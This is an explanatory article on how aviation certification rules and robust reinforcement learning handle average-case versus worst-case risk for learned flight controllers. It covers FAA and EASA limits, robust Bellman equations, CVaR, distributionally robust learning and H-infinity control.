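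Suppose an aircraft crashes only if both its main valve and its backup valve fail. One aircraft in a million is flying with an undetected backup failure, and the main valve fails once in 1,000 hours. The average risk is one in a billion per hour, which meets the target. But the crew of an aircraft with a failed backup faces a risk of one in 1,000 every hour.

EASA in 2020 and the FAA in 2024 adopted limits for this situation, where two failures together would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Under the FAA rule, the designer must first show that adding more protection is impractical. Then the chance of the hidden failure must be no more than one in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be "remote", or about one in 100,000 per hour. The valve example exceeds the second limit by a factor of 100. A design that exactly met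 both limits would still have an average risk of one in 100 million per hour, so the one-in-a-billion target applies as well.

The crew of an airframe with an unlucky combination of parameters is in a similar position.

For jammed control surfaces, the rule assumes that the jam has happened. The aircraft must be able to continue flying and land safely with a surface stuck at any position it normally reaches. This applies to jams in any phase of flight, except just before touchdown if the designer has minimised the risk there. The requirement covers the worst case over a defined set of positions, so a designer cannot excuse a bad result at one position because the surface rarely jams there.

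### Automatic landing rules use both

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), which covers automatic landing systems, sets two acceptable probabilities for each bad outcome:

| Outcome of a landing | Average risk | Limit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
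| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line of a 45 m runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

For the average risk, all the conditions vary as they would in service. They include weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, wind, the guidance signal and the tolerances of the system itself. For the limit risk, one of them stays at its most adverse value while the others vary normally. If $E$ is the bad outcome and $\theta_i$ is one of the conditions, with plausible range $U_i$, the usual requirements are

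$$P(E)\le 10^{-6}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i\,\max_{\theta_i\in U_i} P(E\mid\theta_i)\le 10^{-5}.$$

The second requirement matters only for fairly rare values. If an adverse value occurs in at least one landing in ten, an average risk of one in a million keeps the risk at that value no higher than one in 100,000. But if the value occurs in one landing in 10,000, the same average allows a 1% chance of a bad landing when it does. The second requirement reduces that chance to one in 100,000.

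The rule doesn't cover two conditions being at their worst at the same time. If two independent conditions are each at their worst in one landing in 100, the limit would still allow a risk of up to one in 1,000 when both are.

Wind is an exception to the limit column. When wind is the condition held at its worst, EASA derives the acceptable risk from the average figure and a chart of how often different wind strengths occur. For a landing system at one particular airport, EASA also lets applicants use the limit figures, because the altitude, slope and guidance signal there are known.

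A system that fails the limit test can still gain approval if the manufacturer restricts its use, for example by setting a lower maximum crosswind. That removes the worst conditions from the uncertainty set without improving the controller.

### Military handling-quality levels

Military specifications also relate the quality of control to the probability of a failure. The US specification *Flying Qualities of Piloted Airplanes* (MIL-F-8785C, 1980) defines three levels of handling. At Level 1, the aircraft's handling is clearly adequate for its mission. At Level 2, the pilot can complete the mission, but with more effort or less success. At Level 3, the pilot can still control the aircraft safely, but the workload is excessive or the mission is much less effective.

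An aircraft without failures should have Level 1 handling throughout the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that its missions require. Within that range, failures that reduce handling to Level 2 must occur on fewer than one flight in 100, and those that reduce it to Level 3 on fewer than one in 10,000. For some specific failures, the aircraft must meet a stated level however unlikely the failure is. The successor standard, MIL-STD-1797, keeps the three levels and both kinds of requirement.

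A designer could apply these levels to a learned controller by requiring precise tracking over the common variations in mass and aerodynamics, and only safe control over a wider set that includes ice and damage. Requiring precise tracking over the wider set would make the policy more cautious on ordinary flights than is necessary for safety.

### Average performance with a limit on severe outcomes

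Together, these rules point to a general objective: get the best average performance among policies that keep the risk of each severe outcome low enough. Using the earlier notation, with $F_s$ for a failure condition of severity $s$, it is

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(F_s\mid\pi)\le p_s\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\theta\in U}P(F_s\mid\pi,\theta)\le \ell_s\quad\text{for each } s.$$

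Here $p_s$ is the allowed average risk and $\ell_s$ is the allowed risk under any one plausible set of conditions. Neither regulator writes the rule this way. $\ell_s$ is usually ten times $p_s$ in automatic landing, but 10,000 times $p_s$ for the hidden failures described above. A cautious designer could set the two limits equal.

The constrained objective uses the worst case only for outcomes that hurt people, and the reward doesn't need a penalty for crashes. Maximising the worst-case return, by contrast, would give up fuel economy on every flight to improve it on the worst one, even if no flight was ever in danger.

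The best policy under a constraint is often at the constraint's boundary. In the two-gain example, when $b = 2$ is rare, optimising the average gives a gain just below 1.1, where the system is barely stable. The requirement therefore has to include a margin.

Suppose a learned system suggests fuel-saving cruise speeds to the crew. One version saves 2% of fuel on average but wastes 1% on one flight in 50. Another saves 1% on every flight. An airline should prefer the first because it saves more fuel over the year. The system must still never suggest a speed near the stall or above the aircraft's limit, but a simple check on its output can enforce this. A failure would be more severe if the system also told the crew how much fuel to carry.

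In the landing flare, just before touchdown, the controller raises the nose to slow the descent. A smooth touchdown on the average flight is desirable, but a hard landing can damage the aircraft and a long one can take it off the runway, so the automatic landing limits apply. One accepted way to show that the landing gear stays within its structural limit includes showing that the descent rate at touchdown stays below 10 feet (3 metres) per second, or below the aircraft's certified limit if that is higher.

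The FAA also doesn't let manufacturers average the risk of a short phase over a long flight. For the flare, the guidance limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion landings. An average limit of one in a billion per flight hour would allow one in 100 million landings on ten-hour flights.

If an aircraft is too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, losing the inner pitch-stabilisation loop is catastrophic. The loop must then be stable for every plausible mass, centre of gravity, delay and elevator effectiveness, and no single failure may disable it. Average tracking accuracy is useful only for choosing among controllers that meet these requirements. On a naturally stable aircraft with a pilot ready to take over, the same loss might be classed as only major. The FAA lets designers take crew action into account when they grade a failure's severity, but not as a substitute for appropriate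 design.

### A grading scheme for reinforcement learning

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, apply this kind of grading to learned systems. They assign each system one of four levels based on the severity of the worst foreseeable outcome and the system's autonomy, which ranges from advising a person to acting alone. Each level adds requirements to those below it, and an applicant who is unsure should choose the stricter level.

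| Level | Worst foreseeable outcome | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minor: reduced safety margins that the operator can cover | A declaration that the system is robust and that the tests covered a fair number of cases |
| C | Major: less efficient operations, discomfort or a few injuries | Extensive tests over the expected range of operations |
| B | Hazardous: loss of safe control, possible deaths | The same tests, plus safeguards against rare events |
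| A | Catastrophic: loss of safe control, possibly many deaths | Tests over all ranges of operation and worst-case scenarios, plus safeguards that predict hazards and detect untested states or actions |

Worst-case testing appears explicitly only at level A. Simulator requirements also become stricter from level D to level A. At level D, the applicant declares that the simulator represents the real environment fairly. At level A, training must take place in a safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, and the applicant must identify, test and validate all possible ranges of uncertainty. Any change to a level A policy requires a new certification.

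The scheme is a proposal, and parts of it would be hard to apply to flight control. At levels A and B, it limits neural network policies to state-action combinations that the applicant has already tested. A flight controller reads continuous measurements, so it almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. To apply this limit, someone would have to decide how far a new state can be from a tested one, or prove something about the states in between.

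Ribeiro and colleagues also rate attitude control as highly critical but place it in the lower category for autonomy, which they associate with decision support. But an attitude controller directly moves the elevator many times a second, so a pilot may be able to disconnect it but can't approve each command. For an inner loop, the severity of a failure and how much time someone has to intervene seem more useful than a general autonomy rating.

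Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 articles and found that most proposed uses of AI in aerospace are less critical than this. They classified only three applications as hazardous.

### Balloons and driverless cars

Some learned controllers can reasonably be judged mostly on their average performance. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a controller for the balloons of Loon, a sister company of Google that provided internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines for steering, so the controller moved them up and down to find winds that would keep them within 50 kilometres of a ground station.

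In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous algorithm, and used less power. When a balloon drifted away, people lost some coverage and the balloon could try to return. An hour out of range did about the same harm whenever it happened, so the average time in range was a good measure of what the company wanted. It wouldn't have properly measured the risk of a different kind of failure, such as a burst balloon or a loss of power.

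Driverless cars are a harder case, because their failures can kill people. Suppose that, over hundreds of millions of miles, a company's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. Several then drive into a section of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the cars from freeways while still allowing them on city streets.

Trusting the average and imposing the ban can both be reasonable. The crash figure would be strong evidence that the cars prevent injuries overall, and a regulator who ignored it could cause more harm by keeping human drivers on the road. But the figure combines all the conditions in which the cars drive, and closed freeways are such a tiny share of them that even very dangerous behaviour there would barely change the total. The ban restricts the conditions of use, much as an aircraft manufacturer might lower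 the crosswind limit for automatic landing.

Averages also work better for cars than for aircraft because injury crashes are common enough to count and a car can often stop when its controller can't handle a situation. An aircraft in a landing flare has a few seconds to touch down safely or climb away.

### Could a large enough crash cost replace the worst case?

In the two-gain example, when the probabilities were known, the safe gain had the better average if the crash cost was large enough. An economist might therefore object that a separate limit on crashes is unnecessary, and that designers should follow expected-utility theory by weighting the cost of every outcome by its probability and choosing the policy with the best total. A limit on the average crash probability even implies a price for risk, since refusing a saving to avoid some extra risk treats that risk as costing more than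 the saving.

This objection is strong. Suppose an airliner burns $2,000 of fuel an hour, a new policy saves 1% of that, and a crash costs $3 billion. The $20 hourly saving would justify an extra crash risk of nearly 7 in a billion per hour, but the regulatory target allows only one in a billion for the whole failure condition. If these numbers were reliable, meeting the target would force airlines to give up fuel savings worth more than the expected crash losses it prevented.

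Nobody has reliable estimates of risks this small. If the extra risk were one in 10 million per flight hour, the expected crash cost would be $300 an hour, far more than the policy saves. Ten million flight hours without a crash would not rule this out, because a fleet with that risk would have a 37% chance of flying that long without one.

A decision theorist can handle uncertainty about a probability by averaging over its possible values. Suppose the designer is 99% confident that a policy's extra risk is one in a billion, but allows a 1% chance that a flaw makes it one in 100,000. The average extra risk is then about one in 10 million, and the policy should not be flown. If the chance of a flaw is 0.01% instead, the average is about two in a billion, and the policy should be flown. Both calculations are valid, but the decision depends on whether the designer's doubt about the policy is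 1% or 0.01%, and little evidence could distinguish the two.

Reducing the damage a suspected flaw could do is more useful than refining a guess about how likely it is. If the policy is safe across the whole uncertainty set, the decision no longer depends on how often each condition in the set occurs. Worst-case design is therefore a practical response to poor knowledge of probabilities, and it can be justified within expected-utility theory. The case for it is weaker when engineers have good data or when failures are mild, and the expected-utility calculation is then the better guide.

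The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it asks applicants to allow for this conservatively. Applicants who can't validate a critical assumption should add a safety margin or show that their conclusion holds across the range of uncertainty.

For some equipment, the FAA doesn't rely on probabilities. It considers the circumstances of a brake failure too varied to predict how often one will occur or what will follow, so it requires that no single brake failure more than double the aircraft's stopping distance. Similarly, it sets design or reliability requirements for certain evacuation equipment because it can't estimate the probability of the many situations that lead to an evacuation.

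### Plausible conditions, not all conceivable ones

An aircraft can't be safe in every imaginable condition, since a strong enough gust would break any wing. The FAA requires equipment to work in the conditions an aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, including turbulence, lightning and rain. Certification standards and precedent limit how severe those conditions have to be. Designers generally may not let a single failure combined with bad weather cause a catastrophe, but they don't have to combine the failure with weather whose probability is itself extremely remote.

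Once a condition is in the set, its rarity usually matters much less. For example, if a manufacturer designs an aircraft to fly in cloud, the safety analysis normally assumes that the aircraft is in cloud when a relevant failure occurs. Aviation's worst-case analysis therefore uses probability mainly to decide which conditions to include. A mistake in that decision can leave out the condition that causes an accident. Ribeiro and colleagues' level A requirement to cover "all possible ranges" of uncertainty would need a similar limit on which conditions to include before anyone could meet it.

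Engineers often choose the set's boundary by hand. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, argue that this can produce overly cautious controllers and doesn't indicate how likely the real system is to fall inside the set. Their method instead predicts a system's dynamics from its design, measures the prediction errors on a separate group of examples, and makes the set large enough to contain a new system with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, but the new system has to come from the same population as the examples.

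The number of examples limits how high that probability can be. To leave out no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of new systems, the basic method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples, which is 19 for 95% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and almost a billion to leave out only one system in a billion. For catastrophic failures, engineers therefore have to extend the set beyond what the data can support, using physical limits or restrictions on where and when the aircraft may fly.

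## What does it mean mathematically to optimise for the worst case, and what does it cost?

Once engineers have chosen an uncertainty set, they have to find the policy whose worst result over that set is as good as possible. There are far too many policies and possible aircraft to test every pairing, so the standard method splits a flight into single decisions and assumes the worst at each one separately. This makes the problem solvable, but it also allows for combinations of conditions that no real aircraft could have.

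### A single decision

Suppose a controller can fly a manoeuvre fast or slow. An upset, such as a stall, costs 100 points either way.

| Action | Reward | Upset probability (nominal) | Upset probability (at most) | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1% | 5% | 9 | 5 |
| Slow | 8 | 0.5% | 1% | 7.5 | 7 |

The nominal value of flying fast is $10 - 0.01\times 100 = 9$, and its worst-case value is $10 - 0.05\times 100 = 5$. A designer who trusts the nominal probabilities chooses fast, and one who plans for the worst case chooses slow. Compared with flying fast, the value of flying slow is 1.5 points lower per manoeuvre if the nominal probabilities are right, and 2 points higher if both probabilities are at their limits.

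The worst-case choice depends on the limits. If engineers could show that fast flight causes an upset less than 3% of the time, its worst-case value would exceed 7 and the choice would switch back to fast flight.

### The robust Bellman equation

A flight contains thousands of decisions, and each one affects the situation in which the next is made. A Markov decision process describes this with a list of states, the actions available, the rewards, and the probability of reaching each next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities $P$ can be anything in an uncertainty set $U$, and the aim is to find

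$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in U}\ R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under the probabilities $P$, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out how to solve this problem. Full journal versions of both papers appeared in 2005. Nilim and El Ghaoui started from the problem of routing aircraft.

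Taking the minimum is like letting an opponent see the policy and then pick the most damaging probabilities in the set. Researchers often call this opponent "nature".

Suppose only one decision remains. The controller picks an action, the opponent picks the worst probabilities for it, and the result is the worst-case value of that state, as in the fast and slow example. Now suppose two decisions remain. The return is the reward for this step plus whatever follows. If the opponent's choice now doesn't restrict its choice later, it will do as much damage as it can later in any case, so the controller can replace everything after this step with the worst-case value of the next state. Repeating the argument for longer flights gives the robust Bellman equation:

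$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Here $v(s)$ is the worst-case return from state $s$, $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of plausible next-state probabilities after that action. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum.

The 100-point loss from an upset would also come from this equation, as the difference in value between normal flight and an upset. If the worst-case recovery from an upset is harder than the nominal one, the loss might rise to 150, and the worst-case values of fast and slow would fall to 2.5 and 6.5. Assuming the worst at later steps therefore lowers these values further than assuming it at this step alone.

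To solve the equation, a computer starts from any guess for $v$, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 690 passes at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 6,900 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

Every pass must also find the worst probabilities for every state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that, for well-chosen sets, this increases computing time by only a logarithmic factor, and concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's experiments, the robust calculation took a little under twice as long as the standard one with 500 states, but nearly five times as long with 2,000. He called the tests preliminary and the code unoptimised.

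Aircraft are too large a problem for either version. A simple aircraft model has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. Dividing each into ten levels gives a trillion states. Neural networks can approximate $v$ without listing the states, but training still has to search for the worst probabilities. In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) judge that this nested search takes too much computation for large problems, and they train on models sampled from the set instead. Sampling takes less computation, but the policy then learns to do well on average over the set, with no guarantee of how it performs on the worst model.

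### Why rectangular sets overstate the danger

The derivation assumed that the opponent's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choice anywhere else. A set with this property is called rectangular, because it is the product of separate sets for each state and action, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals:

$$U = \prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

A real aircraft has one mass, one centre of gravity and one elevator, and they affect the transition probabilities in every state. A rectangular set ignores this link. Suppose the chance of an upset is 5% in the climb and 1% in the landing flare when the centre of gravity is at its aft limit, and the reverse when it is at its forward limit. The true worst case over a flight is a 5.95% chance of at least one upset. A rectangular set allows 5% in both phases, or 9.75% in total, because it lets the centre of gravity be at its aft limit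 in the climb and its forward limit in the flare.

Iyengar gives a purer example, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose between 10 and 50 of the balls are blue. The chance of red is one in three however many are blue. But a rectangular model lets the opponent assume a different number of blue balls at each step. With 10 blue balls, the chance that the ball isn't green is 40 in 90. With 50, the chance that a ball that isn't green is red is 30 in 80. The product is one in six, which would require an urn with only 15 red balls.

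Rectangularity also lets the probabilities change each time the aircraft returns to the same state, but this matters less. Iyengar proved that if a policy always responds to a state in the same way, its worst-case value is the same whether the opponent can change the probabilities on each visit or has to fix them once for each state and action. For such a policy, the exaggeration therefore comes from incompatible probabilities in different states.

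The change over time does matter for a policy with memory. Against a rectangular set, remembering past observations brings no benefit, because what happened earlier doesn't limit what the opponent can do next. On a real aircraft with a fixed payload, a policy can infer the payload early in the flight and adjust, as the adaptive policy of Raguse and colleagues does, but a rectangular analysis doesn't account for this benefit.

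### Sets that link the states

Researchers have proposed several less pessimistic sets. One type, called s-rectangular, makes the opponent commit to its probabilities in each state before seeing the action, unlike the sa-rectangular sets used above. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes this opponent as a weaker form of nature.

In the fast and slow example, suppose only one of the two upset probabilities can be at its limit at any time. A controller that always flies slow is still guaranteed only 7. One that flies fast at random one time in nine averages 7.22, whichever probability is at its limit. The best policy against an s-rectangular set may therefore have to be random. Grand-Clément points out that randomisation can be hard to explain to practitioners, because a random number generator makes part of the decision. It would also make a flight controller harder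 to test, since the same inputs could produce different commands.

Committing in advance still doesn't link different states. To link them, *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors, so that a change in one factor affects many states. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that this structure, called r-rectangularity, still allows efficient computation, and that neither r-rectangularity nor s-rectangularity is a special case of the other.

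A different approach gives the opponent a fixed error budget for the whole problem, so more error in one state leaves less for the others. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this as an example of a non-rectangular set, and links the efficiency of the search for the worst case to how close the set is to rectangular.

The problem becomes very hard if the designer places no restrictions on the uncertainty set. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in reasonable time. The best policy may also need to remember the whole history of the flight. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), without rectangularity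 there is no longer a step that shrinks the error on every pass.

For an aircraft, the natural uncertainty set is defined by ranges for a few physical quantities, such as mass, centre of gravity and delay, and it isn't rectangular. An engineer can search it directly by simulating a given policy at many combinations of these quantities. This keeps the physical links between states, but a finite search can miss the worst combination. A rectangular set that contains every aircraft in the original set gives a valid lower bound on performance, but the bound may be far too low.

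### CVaR as a form of robustness

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is also a worst case over a set of probabilities, in which no case may be more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as assumed. If case $i$ has assumed probability $p_i$ and return $R_i$, and the opponent replaces $p_i$ with $q_i$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_q \sum_i q_i R_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

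The opponent does the most damage by raising the probability of the worst case to its limit, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. All the probability then lies on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original cases, so the expected result is their average.

The worst-case values in the fast and slow example are CVaRs. For fast flight, the upset probability rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%, so the worst-case value is the average over the worst 20% of manoeuvres, which is 5. For slow flight, the probability at most doubles, so the worst-case value is the average over the worst 50%, which is 7. If both actions use the same $\alpha$, slow flight is the better choice when $\alpha$ is below 25%.

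This equivalence gives a designer another way to choose $\alpha$. Someone who believes the assumed probabilities could be wrong by a factor of up to 20 can use the worst 5%. CVaR still does not protect against a condition the simulator never produces.

It also matters whether the designer applies the limit to a whole flight or to each step. With a limit of a factor of 20 for the whole flight, no sequence of events can become more than 20 times as likely, whereas with the same limit per step, a bad sequence could become 400 times as likely after two steps. The per-step limit fits the robust Bellman equation but is much more pessimistic.

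### Distributionally robust learning

In distributionally robust learning, the uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution within a chosen distance of the nominal one. The designer's choice of distance measure determines which errors the policy is trained to handle.

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the next state is on the path (worth 100) with probability 90%, off the path (worth 60) with probability 9%, and an upset (worth 0) with probability 1%. The average value is 95.4. If the opponent may move 5% of the probability, it moves all of it from the best outcome to the worst, and the average falls to 90.4.

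When there are many possible next states, a computer can avoid searching over every way of moving the probability by solving an equivalent problem that involves a single number, a cap on the values of the next states. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives this equivalent problem, which keeps the computation manageable in each pass of the robust Bellman equation.

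The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}$, suits sets built from data. It is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the estimate $\hat p$, so these sets, like CVaR, don't account for unseen events. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability moves. It can allow for a next state in which the aircraft is slightly lower or more steeply banked than expected, without allowing a jump to the far side of the flight envelope.

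A simpler choice, the contamination set, lets the opponent pick the next state freely with probability $\delta$ at every step. For a controller that issues 50 commands a second, even $\delta = 0.001$ means that about once every 20 seconds the aircraft could jump from level cruise straight into the worst state in the model. No policy can prepare for that, so the worst-case value mostly reflects jumps that are physically impossible.

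### How many samples robust learning needs

Robustness doesn't always require more data. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable gap between the learned policy's worst-case return and the best possible one. For a total variation set of radius $\rho$, Chi and colleagues report that the number of simulated transitions needed grows as

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

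apart from constants and logarithms. No method can do substantially better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the robust problem therefore needs about a tenth as many samples.

This is probably because the opponent can always move some probability to the worst state, wherever the aircraft is. That limits how much better one state can be than another, so there is less to learn. Other distances don't necessarily share this advantage. Chi and colleagues note that with the chi-squared divergence, robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning.

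These counts assume a finite list of states and a simulator that the learner can start from any of them. They measure only how many samples the learner needs to find the best policy for a given set, so a small count is not evidence that the real aircraft is in the set.

Most of this theory relies on the discount factor. For a task that continues indefinitely, such as holding position or cruising efficiently, the average reward per step can be a better measure. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that the average-reward problem is harder because, without a discount factor, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation no longer automatically shrinks the error.

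They found a measure of error that does shrink, based only on the differences between the values of states. This let them prove that a learner can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust average using a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. For one of their methods, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs for contamination sets, but to the square of that number for total variation and Wasserstein sets.

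The average-reward proofs assume that the system keeps mixing, so that its long-run average doesn't depend on where it starts. A crash violates this assumption because an aircraft can't return from one. If all policies have some chance of crashing on each flight and the simulation never resets, they all crash eventually and have the same long-run average. Average-reward results are therefore useful for comparing how efficient controllers are in continuing operation, but not for limiting the chance of losing the aircraft.

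### H-infinity control

Control engineers have their own worst-case method, H-infinity control, which they have used since the 1980s. It limits how much the loop can amplify a disturbance. Let $w(t)$ be the disturbance at step $t$, such as a gust, and let $z(t)$ be the error that matters, such as a deviation in pitch. The controller has an amplification of at most $g$ if, starting from rest,

$$\sum_t z(t)^2 \le g^2\sum_t w(t)^2 \quad\text{for every disturbance } w.$$

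The designer looks for a controller with a small $g$. The limit doesn't depend on probabilities, so it holds for a gust that arrives at the worst moment as well as for random turbulence. But it applies to totals over time, so it doesn't directly limit the largest single deviation, and a stronger gust can still cause a larger deviation. The standard calculation also assumes a linear plant, which is no longer true when an actuator saturates.

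H-infinity control protects against a wrong model only if the designer includes the model's errors in the problem. Take the two-gain example again, where the pitch error follows $x(t+1) = (1.2 - bk)\,x(t)$, and add a disturbance $w(t)$ to the right-hand side. The largest amplification from $w$ to $x$ is

$$g = \frac{1}{1-|1.2-bk|}.$$

At the modelled elevator strength of $b = 1$, the gain $k = 1.2$ has an amplification of 1, the lowest possible, and $k = 0.96$ has 1.32. An H-infinity design for this exact plant therefore gives $k = 1.2$, which makes the system diverge when the real elevator has $b = 2$.

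To fix this, the designer can treat the error in $b$ as another source of disturbance. If the model uses 1.25, the middle of the range from 0.5 to 2, the real value differs from it by at most 60%, and the error adds a disturbance of up to 0.6 times the intended correction. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if 0.6 times the amplification from disturbance to correction is below 1, because each round of this feedback is then weaker than the one before. The product is 0.72 for $k = 0.96$ and 1.29 for $k = 1.2$, so only the lower gain meets this condition.

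The test also covers an elevator whose strength changes at every step. This is useful for faults that develop in flight, but if the error stays fixed, the test can reject a safe controller.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What may vary | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Markov decision process | Transition probabilities within the set | A lower limit on the average return for every model in the set | Unlucky individual flights, and models outside the set |
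| CVaR | The probabilities of the assumed cases, by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$ | The average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ | Cases with zero assumed probability, and the worst single case |
| Distributionally robust learning | The next-state distribution, within a chosen distance | A lower limit on the average return within that distance | Larger errors, and those the distance rules out |
| H-infinity control | Any disturbance with a finite total | A limit on total error relative to total disturbance | Peak errors, saturation, and model errors the designer didn't include |

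None of these guarantees rules out a crash. To come closer to ruling one out, the designer has to define the reward or error so that any crash would break a set limit, and then prove that the policy stays within that limit. For a neural network trained by trial and error, the equations define only the goal, and training may fall short of it.

### Performance lost in ordinary conditions

A policy that is best for the worst case usually isn't best for ordinary flights. Iyengar measured the loss on randomly generated problems in which the controller decides when to stop a process. The robust policies were computed using sets of probabilities that contained the true ones with 95% confidence. Their reward was about 15% lower than that of the ordinary policies under nominal conditions, but more than two and a half times as high under worst-case conditions. Iyengar suggests that the loss was small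 because the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states.

The loss grows as the set expands to include conditions far from the nominal one. In the two-gain example, the best worst-case gain for elevator strengths from 0.5 to 2 is 0.96, which raises the cost of an ordinary flight from 1.00 to 1.06. Extending the upper limit to 4 lowers the best worst-case gain to 0.53 and raises the cost of an ordinary flight to 1.80, because the controller has to correct every error gently in case the elevator is four times as strong as modelled.

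If the set is too large, no good controller exists. In this example, a fixed gain works for the whole range of $b$ only if the largest value is less than eleven times the smallest. If the pitch error doubled at every step without control, instead of growing by 20%, the ratio would have to be below three. If the set includes an elevator that works backwards, no fixed gain works, because a command that corrects the error on one aircraft makes it worse on another. In that case the designer has to narrow the set, change the aircraft or use a controller that can identify the plant in flight.

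A set that is too small is more dangerous, because the calculation looks successful and does not reveal the mistake. Suppose engineers believe that fast flight causes an upset at most 2% of the time. Its worst-case value is then 8, and the worst-case method chooses fast over slow. If the true limit is 5%, the real worst-case value is 5.

### Estimating the set from data

Data can help engineers choose the size of the set. Iyengar's sets contain every distribution $p$ that is statistically consistent with $n$ observations of the same action in the same state. With two possible outcomes, such as upset or no upset, the 95% set is

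$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le \frac{1.92}{n}.$$

If fast flight causes one upset in 100 trials, the set includes upset probabilities up to about 3.5%, and the worst-case value of flying fast is 6.5. Flying slowly is then better if the upper limit on its own upset probability stays at 1%. With ten upsets in 1,000 trials, the estimate for fast flight is still 1%, but the limit falls to about 1.7%. The worst-case value of flying fast rises to 8.3, which makes it the better choice. More data therefore recovers some of the performance lost to caution.

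The formula is reliable only for large samples, though. For one upset in 100 trials, it gives a limit of 3.5%, while an exact calculation gives about 5.4%. Upsets are rare by design, so engineers have the least data on the most important probabilities.

The 95% confidence also applies to only one state-action pair. With 1,000 pairs, about 50 of the sets would fail to contain the true values on average. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 sets are right, the designer might need 99.995% confidence in each, which makes every set larger. The rectangular model then allows the worst case in every set to occur at once.

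The shape of the uncertainty set also matters. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each transition probability its own interval can represent the statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Sets based on the likelihood of the data avoid this because they limit the total departure from the estimate.

For continuous linear systems, *Coarse-ID Control* describes a similar procedure. Engineers excite the system with small random inputs, fit a model, estimate how wrong it could be, and design a controller that stabilises every model consistent with the data. The example is a simulated data centre whose three server racks each heat up by 1% per step without cooling. With little data, the fitted model may show a rack cooling by itself. A controller designed for this model alone then saves electricity by barely cooling the rack, which overheats. In the simulations, such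 controllers often failed to stabilise the real system. According to the article, however, they seem to work quite well in industry.

Patel and colleagues built uncertainty sets from prediction errors on earlier designs and tested them on 1,000 simulated airfoils. When their controller stabilised the airfoil, its cost was typically 0.1% above that of a controller designed for the exact dynamics. But it failed to stabilise 27% of the airfoils, compared with 89% for a standard H-infinity design. On a simulated electrical microgrid, H-infinity did better, with a failure rate of 6.5% compared with 41% for the new method.

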